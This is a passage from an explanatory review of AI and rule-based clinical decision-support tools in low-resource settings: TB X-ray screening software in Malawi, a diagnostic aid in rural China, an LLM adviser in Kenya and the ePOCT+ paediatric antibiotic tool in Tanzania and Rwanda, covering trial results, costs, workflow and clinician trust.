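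### The PROSPECT trial

MacPherson's team tested the software in PROSPECT, a randomised trial at Bangwe Health Centre in Blantyre, Malawi. Nurses, clinical officers and HIV counsellors staff the clinic, which has no doctors. About 18% of adults in the city have HIV. Because HIV makes TB more likely and harder to diagnose, the trial combined TB screening with HIV testing.

Between November 2018 and November 2019, the team randomised 1,462 adults with a cough of any duration. In the usual-care arm, patients joined the queue and clinic staff decided which tests to order. In the HIV arm, research staff offered an oral HIV test and took anyone with confirmed HIV to register for treatment.

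Patients in the X-ray arm got the same offer of HIV testing and a chest X-ray, which version 5 of CAD4TB scored on a computer at the clinic. Patients whose X-rays scored 45 or more gave sputum for an Xpert test on site, and the clinic's TB officer started treatment if the test was positive. Everyone else went back to the queue. The team had chosen 45 after pilot studies and discussions with the developer. For safety, a radiologist elsewhere also read every X-ray, and the team phoned patients with abnormal findings.

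The main outcome was time to TB treatment, measured up to day 56. To find undiagnosed cases, the team then took sputum from the participants they could trace.

| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Median days to treatment, among those treated | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started treatment on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
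| Undiagnosed or untreated TB at day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated HIV at day 56 | 10 of 377 | 2 of 414 | 1 of 415 |

Patients in the X-ray arm started TB treatment at 2.86 times the rate of those in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87). The interval is wide because only 28 people in the trial started treatment. The team had expected 17% of patients to start it, or about 80 in each arm. They suspect that HIV treatment, preventive drugs and earlier case-finding campaigns had made TB rarer in Blantyre.

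The day-56 results do not fit well with this gain. If the X-rays had found cases that usual care missed, the usual-care arm should have had more undiagnosed TB by then, but the two arms had two cases each. MacPherson and colleagues could not explain this and suggest it may be chance. Treated and missed cases together total 7 in the usual-care arm and 17 in the X-ray arm, so the X-ray arm may have started with more people with TB. Some cases could also have been missed at day 56, when 19% of the usual-care patients had no TB result.

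### The contribution of the X-ray

Seven more people started TB treatment in the arm that added the X-ray step to HIV testing than in the arm with HIV testing alone, and the rate was 1.89 times as high (0.80 to 4.46). With HIV testing alone, the rate was 1.51 times that of usual care (0.49 to 4.62). Both intervals include 1 (no effect), so only the combined package clearly beat usual care. The X-ray step probably accounts for more of the gain than HIV testing does, but the trial was too small to establish this.

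The benefit for HIV is easier to attribute, because HIV testing alone reduced the share of patients with undiagnosed or untreated HIV from 2.7% to 0.5%, and adding the X-ray made no clear difference. No arm had X-rays without HIV testing, so the trial did not directly measure how well the X-ray step would work alone.

Besides the software, the X-ray step included an on-site Xpert machine and research staff to guide patients through the process. Of the 497 patients in this arm, 448 had an X-ray, and the software gave 305 of them a score of 45 or more. Xpert tests on 279 of those 305 found 12 cases, and all 12 patients started treatment. The software therefore ruled out a sputum test for only about a third of the patients who had an X-ray. MacPherson and colleagues point out that a clinic that consistently followed Malawi's national rules would have tested a similar share of patients. Some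 of the gain may therefore have come from ensuring that patients got the sputum test. A fourth arm that offered Xpert to everyone with a cough could have measured how much.

### Treatment started as an outcome

PROSPECT did not measure how accurately the software reads X-rays. MacPherson's team took no sputum at the first visit from patients who scored below 45, so they could not calculate the software's sensitivity.

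The trial's outcome covers most of the steps between an X-ray and a healthier patient, including the patients who miss a step. One in ten patients in the X-ray arm never had the X-ray, and 9% of those with high scores did not complete the sputum test. The result also depends on how much the clinic already tested for TB. A mediocre X-ray reader can raise the number of people treated in a clinic that seldom tests, but even a perfect one would find few extra cases where staff already send every patient with a cough for Xpert.

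The number of patients who started treatment is an imperfect measure of benefit, because it includes people treated for a disease they do not have. All 15 patients treated in the X-ray arm had laboratory-confirmed TB, compared with three of the five treated under usual care, so overtreatment is unlikely to explain the increase. Starting treatment also doesn't guarantee a cure. Deaths by day 56 were similar in the three arms (three, three and four), but the trial was too small to detect a realistic difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence on cure and survival as limited.

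### Cost over eight weeks

HIV testing added $3.58 per participant to the cost of usual care, and the full package added $19.92. The X-ray step therefore cost about $16 per participant, or roughly $1,170 for each additional person who started TB treatment.

MacPherson and colleagues also calculated the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. HIV testing cost $901 per QALY and the full package $4,620. Malawi has no official limit on spending per QALY, so the team used several, up to $1,200, which is three times the country's annual output per person. HIV testing had an 84% chance of meeting the $1,200 limit, and the full package had no chance. Patients in both arms reported the same small improvement in quality of life over usual care, so the X-ray step added cost without a measurable health gain. Cutting the price of an X-ray from $11 to $5 reduced the package's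 cost only to about $3,600 per QALY.

The analysis covered only eight weeks, which is a short time in which to judge a TB programme. It did not count the deaths that earlier treatment can prevent months later, or the infections it can prevent in patients' families. Sputum tests were the main cost, and a programme can do fewer of them by raising the software's cut-off.

### Moving the cut-off

The figures for a worked example come from *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024), a test of 12 products on X-rays from 774 people in a South African survey, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed TB. Raising the cut-off for version 7 of CAD4TB from 3 to 12 lowered its sensitivity from 89.9% to 81.0% and raised its specificity from 55.7% to 70.6%.

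Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 2% have TB, the share that Qin and colleagues used in their own model. At the lower cut-off the software flags 0.899 × 20 ≈ 18 of the 20 sick people and 0.443 × 980 ≈ 434 of the 980 healthy ones. If everyone flagged gives sputum and the sputum test makes no mistakes, the results are:

| Cut-off | Cases found | Cases missed | Sputum tests | Tests per case found |
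|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 452 | 25 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 304 | 19 |

Raising the cut-off saves 148 tests and misses about two more cases. Finding each extra case at the lower cut-off therefore takes about 80 tests, far more than the average of 25. The extra testing may be worthwhile for a disease that kills and spreads, but only if the laboratory can do the work. If it can run 300 tests for every 1,000 people screened, a cut-off of 3 creates a growing backlog. In Manila, staff worried that they would lose patients if results were slow, because many people in the district moved often for work.

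### Site, past tuberculosis and HIV

Scores from different versions of the software are not comparable, so the cut-offs of 3 and 12 cannot be judged against the 45 used in PROSPECT. Even the same version can need different cut-offs in different places. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which version 7 of CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a cut-off of 50. In the South African survey, that cut-off would have found only 64% of cases, or 13 of the 20 in the example. Almost half of the people in the South African sample had no symptoms, and some may have had early disease that barely showed on an X-ray.

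Accuracy also depends on which people without TB a study includes. Sung's team screened 52,835 people in Uganda, including passers-by at markets and transport hubs. At a cut-off of 0.1, qXR had an estimated sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84%. In South Africa, an earlier version of qXR had a specificity of only 62% at the same sensitivity. The South African sample contained only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so those without TB were harder to tell apart from TB patients. Among 1,000 people, 20 of them with TB, the Ugandan specificity would produce 161 false alarms and the South African specificity 369.

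The Ugandan sensitivity estimate is uncertain because the team took no sputum from the 83% of people who scored below 0.1 and assumed that one in 1,000 of them had TB. If the true figure were three in 1,000, the sensitivity would fall from 90% to 75%.

Past TB causes a larger and more consistent problem, because it can leave scars that resemble active disease. At a cut-off of 0.5 in South Africa, qXR correctly gave a negative result to 87% of people without current TB who had never had the disease, but to only 37% of those who had. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) also reports that most products were less accurate in people who had had TB, and that the X-ray machine affected some products' results. Former patients made up 4% to 5% of the participants in PROSPECT, but 24% of the sample from Lusaka, Zambia, that Somwe,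 Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) used in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm*. The same software would probably produce many more false alarms in a population like Lusaka's than in Blantyre.

The effect of HIV is less clear. Qin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which older versions of CAD4TB did significantly worse in people with HIV. In their own data, accuracy was generally a little lower with HIV, but the difference could be due to chance, and only 65 of the TB cases had HIV. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* evaluates the same version of CAD4TB that PROSPECT used, in 9,914 people in rural South Africa. HIV made no difference to its performance, although only 99 participants had TB. Both studies had too few TB cases to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

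One response to such differences is to give each group its own cut-off. Sung and colleagues calculated the score at which 2% of people would test positive: 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 or over. Using separate cut-offs by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% with no increase in false alarms. The gain is small, but it takes little extra work where the programme already records age and sex.

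### World Health Organization policy

WHO (2021) recommended that the software "may be used in place of human readers" for screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. Triage sorts patients who have come for care, while screening also reaches people who have not. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its expert panel had compared three products with human readers and found substantial overlap between the software's range of accuracy and the readers'. The panel thought the comparison might understate the software's value, since many clinics rely on staff with no training in radiology. According to Malawi Liverpool Wellcome's *Study Shows Robust Digital X-Ray Equipment Can Help in Diagnosing Pulmonary TB*, the PROSPECT team shared its results with the panel.

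WHO expects to find TB in 10% to 20% of triage patients and in fewer than 5% of people in screening programmes. PROSPECT was a triage trial, but only 4% of the patients tested after a high score had TB. Cost and yield could be better in a clinic with more TB.

WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in its guideline on TB and other illnesses. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved the six products in June 2025 after an independent evaluation. The age limit remains, and patients who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before they start treatment. WHO advises programmes to set their own cut-offs and has published a toolkit for doing so. Carnimeo and colleagues consider the toolkit the most rigorous method, but warn that the study it requires may be impractical for some programmes.

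### When staff overrule the score

There is little evidence on whether staff are right when they overrule the software. PROSPECT provides almost none, because its protocol required a sputum test for every patient with a high score. Many programmes give clinicians more discretion. Most of the early users interviewed for *Early user experience and lessons learned using ultra-portable digital X-ray* had a radiologist or another clinician read the image after the software, and only one site trusted the software to replace a trained radiologist.

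*Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest body of data, from district health facilities in Vietnam. Doctors and the qXR software both read 24,945 X-rays, and the doctors were free to ignore the software's score. The software flagged 2,105 X-rays that the doctors had read as negative, and none of these patients went on to have an Xpert test. The share of them who had TB is therefore unknown, but if it were 5%, for illustration, the facilities would have missed about 105 cases, compared with the 397 they confirmed.

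Doctors also sent patients for testing when the software gave a low score for TB. Of the 720 such patients with a valid result, 10 (1.4%) were positive, compared with 29% of patients when both the doctor's assessment and the software's score indicated TB. Overruling a low score therefore found some cases the software would have missed, one for every 72 valid results.

The doctors and the software came to agree more over time. The software flagged 47% of the X-rays that doctors read as suspicious in the first three months, and 76% in the last three. Innes and colleagues attribute the increase to training. However, the doctors could see the software's score, and the researchers did not know whether the doctors had used it, so the doctors may have become better at reading X-rays, deferred more to the software, or both.

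*Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, a study in Chinese township health centres, shows the decision more clearly because radiologists recorded their own reading before they saw the software's. The software classified 226 X-rays as active TB that the radiologists had read as negative. The radiologists changed their minds on only 30 of these (13%). The software was more sensitive than the radiologists and similarly specific, so they probably rejected some correct advice.

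In Manila, staff could refer a patient despite a low score, and several valued this. One rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100, because it had cleared X-rays on which they could "clearly see that there is something there". Staff grew more confident as they saw how many sputum tests came back positive at each score, and as the team used those results to adjust the cut-off.

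## Rural China: workflow and trust with a diagnostic aid

In *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied how clinicians used Brilliant Doctor, a tool that suggests diagnoses for any patient who visits a clinic. Clinicians have to judge each suggestion themselves, because no single test can check them all as a sputum test can check the results of tuberculosis software.

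A government agency installed the tool in early 2019 in all 18 small clinics of Pinggu, a rural county in Beijing. Together with two hospitals, these clinics serve more than 400,000 people. Six months later the researchers, who had no ties to the developer or the agency, asked all 18 clinics to take part, and six agreed. They watched clinicians work there for 10 days, four to six hours a day, and asked about what they had seen after a task was finished. They also interviewed 22 clinicians for 40 to 60 minutes each about their work, the tool and their concerns about it.

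Of the 22 clinicians, 11 were physicians, seven were surgeons and four practised traditional Chinese medicine. All but one had at least eight years of experience. Unlike the Thai nurses, who needed someone else to grade a retinal photograph, these clinicians already made diagnoses without help, so the tool had to add to what they could already do.

### What Brilliant Doctor offered

The tool opened in a window beside the patient's electronic record. As the clinician typed in symptoms and history, it listed three possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score, and updated them with every entry. For one patient, the list began with heart attack at 54.44%, followed by gastritis at 2.69%. Below the diagnoses, the tool suggested tests, drugs and treatments. Clinicians could instead click through about 50 screening questions and choose from the resulting diagnoses, and the tool would then fill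 in the record.

The diagnostic aid also warned of risky prescriptions and retrieved similar cases from leading hospitals. A searchable medical reference worked offline because the clinics kept their record systems off the internet for security.

### Ten minutes of questions in a three-minute visit

A doctor typically saw 75 patients a day, for two to four minutes each. Clicking through the questions took at least 10 minutes per patient, or at least 12.5 hours a day for all 75. Visits were also short outside Pinggu. In *The impact of provider-patient communication skills on primary healthcare quality*, people trained to pose as patients made 504 visits to primary care doctors in rural China, and the visits averaged 3.2 minutes.

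Clinicians could have asked the questions only of patients who needed a new diagnosis. They estimated that 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or a hospital referral, so about 15 of the 75 would need one. Spending 10 minutes instead of three on each of those 15 would still add an hour and 45 minutes to the day.

The designers had also assumed a textbook consultation, in which the doctor takes the history, records it, makes a diagnosis and then chooses a treatment. In practice, clinicians asked questions and typed at the same time, while other patients in the room interrupted them. The aid's list improved with each symptom entered, but by the time clinicians had finished typing, they had decided on a diagnosis and no longer needed it.

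With few nurses to take blood pressure or histories, clinicians also left out details the tool needed. These omissions made its suggestions less accurate, which gave clinicians even less reason to enter everything.

### Tests and drugs the clinic did not have

The clinics could do blood tests, urine tests and electrocardiograms, but not CT scans. One clinician described an older patient with a history of bronchitis who was short of breath after a bout of flu and might have pneumonia or emphysema. The tool could suggest the right scans, but the clinician already knew the patient would have to be referred to a hospital for them, so even medically correct advice might not change what the clinician did.

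The tool also suggested drugs that the pharmacy did not stock or that patients could not afford, since it did not account for income or insurance. It had no codes for diagnoses in traditional Chinese medicine, and surgeons found it of little use for wounds and fractures.

Some of these problems came from poor links with other software, which a more accurate model would not have fixed. Brilliant Doctor shared a screen with the patient record but was not properly connected to the laboratory and pharmacy systems. Missing test results made its diagnoses less reliable, and it could not check which drugs were in stock. Clinicians also could not order a suggested test by clicking on it.

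### Suggestions without reasons

The tool highlighted the symptoms behind a suggestion but did not show how it had weighed them. Its drug warnings ranged from advice to be careful to outright prohibition, but explained too little about the danger. Clinicians had to spend time checking suggestions against their own knowledge. They considered the three diagnoses "generally good", but the first was not always right, and a confidence score as low as 30% made them reluctant to trust it. Such a score may fairly reflect the evidence when several diseases cause the same symptoms, so higher scores would not necessarily make a tool safer.

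Most of the clinicians had received very little training, and a few did not know that the tool could retrieve similar cases. Some also disliked being led through a fixed series of questions because they felt it did the reasoning for them, and one said that "diagnosis is not a formula."

Better explanations might increase clinicians' trust without improving diagnosis. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool with 16 clinicians, who could inspect which features of a patient had influenced its predictions. They rated their trust in the tool at 5.18 out of 7 on average and were significantly more confident in their decisions when they used it. Their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve, although a study of 16 people could easily fail to detect a modest gain.

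### Workarounds and valued uses

The tool's window took up a third of the screen and sometimes covered the "Save" button, so clinicians minimised it. Most avoided the click-through questions. Those who tried them ticked "Not applicable" to get past items they would not normally ask about, such as marital status. For repeat prescriptions, they used their own templates in the record system instead of the tool. They kept handwritten lists of the drugs in stock that week, and if they prescribed something that had run out, the pharmacy phoned to ask for a change. These workarounds kept the queue moving, but clinicians made little use of the tool for diagnosis, its main purpose.

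Clinicians found the tool's other functions more useful. Its medical reference was faster than their previous methods of looking up drugs in spreadsheets and notes on the wall or phoning the pharmacy. One physician used the time between patients to read the similar cases as a form of training. When an illness was unfamiliar, the three suggestions reminded clinicians of diseases they might have overlooked. Many also compared the suggestions with their own diagnosis and looked again if the two differed. The comparison takes little time when the two agree, but the added confidence clinicians reported is justified only if the tool is usually right.

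The clinicians also valued the warnings as protection against their own mistakes, such as ordering a CT scan for a pregnant woman or prescribing two drugs that interact. However, one physician expected patients to forgive a doctor they knew if a prescription failed, but to complain if it had come directly from an AI system. The physician asked who would then be responsible.

### Stated trust and advice followed

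Wang and colleagues report that 18 of 20 participants thought the tool already supported their work, but they don't explain why the total is not 22. They also report that clinicians rarely used the tool. Both findings can be true, because a clinician may like the drug reference and ignore the diagnoses. The researchers had no usage logs to show how often clinicians used either feature.

Researchers can observe things that clinicians do but don't think to mention, such as minimising a window, or retaking a rejected photograph as the Thai nurses did. They can use interviews to find out the reasons. A log might show that a doctor dismissed a warning, but researchers have to ask the doctor whether it was wrong, unclear or in the way.

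Neither method could show how often these clinicians followed good or bad advice. The sample may also have been unusually favourable to the tool, because only six clinics, a third of the total, took part, and their heads helped recruit the participants. Still, the participants criticised the tool freely, so they can't have felt much pressure to praise it.

The participants thought a clinician should always verify the tool's advice. Yet one surgeon had followed its dose for a prostate drug, one pill a day, without checking it. He read the drug's description, which allowed one or two pills, only after some patients had taken two on their own initiative and reported that this worked well. This is a single anecdote, but asking participants about trust would probably not have revealed it.

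Clinicians' behaviour may not match the trust they say they have in a tool. A clinician who trusts it completely still can't order a scan that the clinic doesn't offer. Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, a clinician with a full waiting room may accept a doubtful suggestion because checking it would take too long.

An experiment with written cases showed that clinicians can doubt AI advice and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 cases each, with AI advice that was wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points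 lower on a seven-point scale, but accepted it in 374 of 748 cases (50%). They also rejected correct advice in 16% of cases. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong advice may be slightly higher. These rates don't carry over to ordinary practice, because no patient was at risk and few clinics would keep a tool that was wrong half the time.

Specialists may instead rely too little on AI, tending to keep their own answers whether or not the AI is right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time.

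Two newer projects in China combine people's accounts with records of their behaviour. Mu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, plan to interview frequent users, occasional users and non-users in Inner Mongolia. They will ask about specific recent events rather than general impressions, and compare the answers with system logs where available. Lin and Yuan (2026) registered *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, a randomised trial covering 140 villages in Guizhou province. They will use logs and also send people posing as patients, unannounced, to see how doctors treat a known condition. They will later withdraw the app from some doctors to find out whether any improvement lasts without it.

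### Hypertension and diabetes care in Kiambu, Kenya

In *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) evaluated an LLM adviser for chronic diseases at 10 health facilities. The adviser, NCDAI, retrieves relevant reference material before writing its advice. In Pinggu, clinicians skipped the tool for patients with hypertension who needed a repeat prescription. NCDAI is meant for patients with conditions like hypertension, whose diagnosis is often known but whose treatment may need to change.

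The evaluation had three parts. The researchers first reviewed 1,929 patient records to describe care before the tool. Of these patients, 72.8% had a history of hypertension and 43.1% had diabetes. Expert physicians then carried out 300 reviews of NCDAI's recommendations. Finally, the researchers surveyed 29 clinicians and interviewed 11 people who knew the service.

| Expert verdict | Reviews | Share |
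|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 201 | 67.0% |
| Partially agreed | 79 | 26.3% |
| Disagreed | 20 | 6.7% |

The headline figure of 93.3% agreement combines the first two rows. Partial agreement could cover anything from a missing detail to an unsuitable drug, and the experts had reservations about a third of the recommendations. Most disagreements concerned drugs and treatment plans, which are the decisions patients with a known chronic disease need help with. Experts may also accept a plausible plan more readily if they haven't first written their own.

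In the survey, 86% of clinicians rated their computer skills as moderate or good, and 69% already knew of AI in healthcare. These answers suggest staff were ready to try such a tool, but don't show whether anyone followed its advice. None of the three parts measured whether treatment changed or patients' blood pressure fell. The evaluation was also less independent than the Chinese study. Grand Challenges' page on the project's grant, *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support*, names the evaluation's first author, David Kamau, as the person who would build the tool into the county's health information systems.

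The main obstacle reported in the interviews was double data entry. Facilities still kept paper records, so busy staff had to enter the same information on paper and on the computer. Kamau and colleagues conclude that this extra work, rather than reluctance about AI, held back adoption.

Both studies show that clinicians can welcome a tool and still lack the time to use it, but the remedies differ. In Pinggu, the tool needed information that clinicians had no time to collect, so it would have to work with less or gather it some other way. Wang and colleagues propose software that listens to the consultation and fills in the record. In Kiambu, staff recorded information twice, on paper and electronically. A facility could stop this by giving up its paper records if the electronic system was reliable enough to replace them. The Chinese clinicians also had more complaints about the advice itself,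 including that its reasoning was hidden and that it did not account for what the clinic could provide.

### The same obstacles in later tools

Some newer tools avoid several of these problems. The LLM tool in Nairobi described in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* works inside the clinics' electronic record system. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* evaluates AIFYA, another LLM tool, in four newborn units in rural Kenya. AIFYA works offline and follows national guidelines. The project trained and coached 50 health workers, who used it for 550 newborns, and 92% of users called it useful. Experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct. Advice based on local guidelines is more likely to suit the setting, but a recommended drug may still be out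 of stock.

Data entry and poor links between systems have been harder to fix. In a project using AI-assisted diagnostic software, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that only 28% of referral records were complete and that referring doctors made little use of the diagnoses sent back to them. The researchers largely blame poor integration with hospital systems and continued manual entry, much as the clinicians in Pinggu had.

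Many clinicians in China have no such tool. *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* surveyed the attitudes of doctors and medical students in Gansu, one of the country's poorest provinces, to explain low use there. It could neither confirm nor refute any of its five hypotheses. Hospitals and universities had not introduced the tools or trained people to use them, and many of the intended users did not know the tools existed.

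## Tanzania: a rule-based tablet aid for sick children

ePOCT+ is a rule-based tool, a decision tree that runs on a tablet and contains no learned model. It takes a clinician through the care of a sick child under 15 and advises whether the child needs an antibiotic. Researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of children in ordinary clinics, and the results show how much decision support can change in places that lack doctors and tests.

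In Tanzania, as in many poor countries, more than half of the sick children who visit a health facility receive antibiotics, and most of these prescriptions are inappropriate. Clinicians who can't tell a viral infection from a bacterial one often prescribe them to be safe. This overuse contributes to antibiotic resistance.

### A consultation for fever

The clinician, usually a clinical officer or a nurse, enters the child's age and complaints, such as fever and a cough, into the tablet. The tablet then prompts for the symptoms and signs listed in the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), the WHO guideline for low-resource clinics. These include temperature, breathing rate, weight, and danger signs such as convulsions or being unable to drink. The clinician must answer almost all the prompts to move on, but can enter an estimate for temperature or breathing rate.

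The tree selects tests based on the answers. Fever leads to a rapid malaria test. Other possible tests are a haemoglobin test for anaemia and a reading from a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. A fourth test measures C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation and is usually higher in serious bacterial infections than in viral ones.

If the malaria test is negative, the CRP is low and the child has no danger signs, the tree might suggest a diagnosis of viral infection and treatment without antibiotics. The clinician can accept this, reject the diagnosis, add a drug, or ignore the tablet. The last page records whether the child got an antibiotic and whether the clinician referred the child to hospital.

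### The trial in 40 health facilities

Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) helped to develop ePOCT+ and tested it in a cluster-randomised trial, reported in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*. They randomly assigned 20 primary care facilities to ePOCT+ and 20 to usual care, and included 44,306 consultations over 11 months. Clinicians in the usual-care facilities also had tablets, but used them only to record what they did.

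At the first visit for an illness, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 23.2% of children in the ePOCT+ facilities and 70.1% in the others. The adjusted difference was 46.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35.2 to 57.6). The interval is 22 points wide because prescribing varied so much between facilities (the intraclass correlation coefficient was 0.3). A calculation that ignores this clustering gives an interval two points wide.

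These percentages cover only consultations in which the clinician recorded a final treatment. Clinicians completed the ePOCT+ record in 76% of consultations and the usual-care record in 91%. If they skipped ePOCT+ when they had already decided on an antibiotic, the percentages overstate its effect. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting every child without a recorded treatment as having received an antibiotic. The rates were then about 42% with ePOCT+ and 73% with usual care, an adjusted difference of 34 percentage points. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates, and even the lower one is large.

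Research assistants contacted families about a week later. They recorded a clinical failure if the child was neither cured nor improved, or had been hospitalised unexpectedly. The failure rate was 3.7% with ePOCT+ and 3.8% with usual care.

### Non-inferiority

The trial aimed to cure as many children as before with fewer drugs. Most trials test whether one treatment is better than another. Finding no significant difference in such a trial is weak evidence of equal safety, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A non-inferiority trial instead tests whether the new approach is worse by more than a margin set in advance. The new approach passes only if the confidence interval excludes any harm larger than that margin.

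Tan's team set the margin at a relative risk of 1.3. They expected 3% of children to fail treatment under usual care, so they would accept a failure rate below 3.9% with ePOCT+, or up to nine extra failures per 1,000 children. The relative risk was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.10. Even at the upper end of that interval, ePOCT+ would lead to about four extra failures per 1,000 children, while about 470 fewer children would get an antibiotic.

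Poor use of a tool can make non-inferiority easier to show, because it makes the two arms more alike. The main analysis therefore included only consultations with a completed record, but ePOCT+ was also non-inferior when the researchers included the rest.

The overall failure rate could hide harm to the few children who needed an antibiotic, because most of the children would have recovered within a week without treatment. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ arm and 11 in the usual-care arm. The relative risk of death could have been anywhere from 0.24 to 1.84, so the trial did not show that the risk of death was the same in both arms. About 15% of families could not be reached for the day-7 assessment.

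### Observed consultations

In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024), observers sat in on 450 consultations at 18 of the same facilities. They saw clinicians prescribe antibiotics to 37.3% of children with ePOCT+ and 76.4% without it. On the same days, clinicians recorded prescribing them to 30.6% and 67.8%. Clinicians seem to have under-recorded antibiotics by a similar amount in both arms, so this would have had little effect on the difference between the arms.

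Clinicians' examinations of children improved much less. They checked an average of 46.4% of 14 major symptoms and signs with ePOCT+ and 26.3% without it, an adjusted difference of 15.1 percentage points. Even with the tool, they asked about convulsions in only a third of consultations, counted breaths in 29% of the consultations where this was needed, and used the oximeter on 15% of children with a cough or difficulty breathing.

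Yet clinicians used the tablet throughout 95% of these consultations, and it required an answer for nearly all of the 14 items. They must often have entered answers without asking or measuring. Many of those answers were probably right, because a child who is smiling and playing is unlikely to have a danger sign, as Tan and colleagues point out. But if a clinician guesses a breathing rate, the decision tree may give advice that doesn't fit the child, and nobody can detect the error from the record.

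Clinicians also made appropriate antibiotic decisions in 81.9% of observed consultations with ePOCT+ and 51.4% of those without it. The researchers judged each decision against the clinician's own diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis followed by the matching treatment counted as appropriate.

### The algorithm, the tests and the mentoring

Several things besides the decision tree could have reduced antibiotic prescribing at the ePOCT+ facilities. The facilities also received CRP and haemoglobin tests, oximeters and training on the tool. Mentors visited every two to three months and got in touch by phone or group message three or four times a month. Clinicians could compare their facility's antibiotic prescribing with that of others on a shared dashboard.

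Both arms received tablets, basic equipment such as thermometers, and refresher training on IMCI, so the trial can rule these out as explanations for any difference between the arms. It can't separate the effects of the tree, the tests and the mentoring, because no facility received one without the others. Researchers would need more arms to do that, such as one with the tests and mentoring but no tree.

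The observed consultations suggest that mentoring mattered. Mentoring and dashboards focused on antibiotics and tablet use, which changed far more than how clinicians examined children. IMCI uses breathing rate to decide which children with a cough need antibiotics, but clinicians seldom counted it, so better examination can't explain much of the fall in prescribing.

*A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (2017) also provides evidence that the tests mattered. It describes a trial of ePOCT, the predecessor of ePOCT+, at nine clinics in Dar es Salaam. Researchers randomised individual children to ePOCT or to ALMANACH, an electronic decision tree derived from IMCI. ePOCT used CRP and several other tests that IMCI does not. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 11% of children with ePOCT and 30% with ALMANACH, and the ePOCT group had better clinical outcomes.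 Both groups had a decision tree, so the gain came from the tests and the rules built around them. The two trees also differed in other ways, so CRP alone may not explain the whole gain.

### Uptake and consultation time

Clinicians used ePOCT+ in 76% of consultations in the main trial but in almost all of those that observers watched, so they were evidently able to use it more often than they did. Some had to enter the same patient's details in ePOCT+, an electronic medical record and a paper log. Repeated data entry also hindered the chronic-disease tool in Kiambu.

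The trial did not report how long consultations took. *Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care*, a study of ALMANACH in Somalia, reports that the median consultation lasted 4 minutes 18 seconds before the tool was introduced and 7 minutes 12 seconds with it. An earlier Tanzanian study, *Can smartphones and tablets improve the management of childhood illness in Tanzania* (2015), found that consultations with ALMANACH averaged 8.7 minutes. It cites an average of 8.2 minutes for Tanzanian clinicians trained on the paper version of IMCI in 2005. Much of the extra time may therefore come from following the guideline, whether on paper or on a tablet.

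The typical ePOCT+ facility enrolled 127 children a month, or about six per working day, so an extra three minutes per child would add less than 20 minutes a day. Clinics as busy as those in Pinggu could hardly spare three minutes per patient.

### Departures from advice in Rwanda

The most detailed record of how clinicians responded to ePOCT+ comes from 32 Rwandan health centres, where nurses see the children. In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 centres that used the tool with 16 that gave usual care for five months and then adopted it, without assigning the centres at random. Nurses completed the ePOCT+ record in about 70% of consultations. In consultations with a completed record, the antibiotic prescribing rate was 24.5% with ePOCT+ and 70.5% under usual care. The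 rate fell to 27.5% in the usual-care centres after they adopted the tool.

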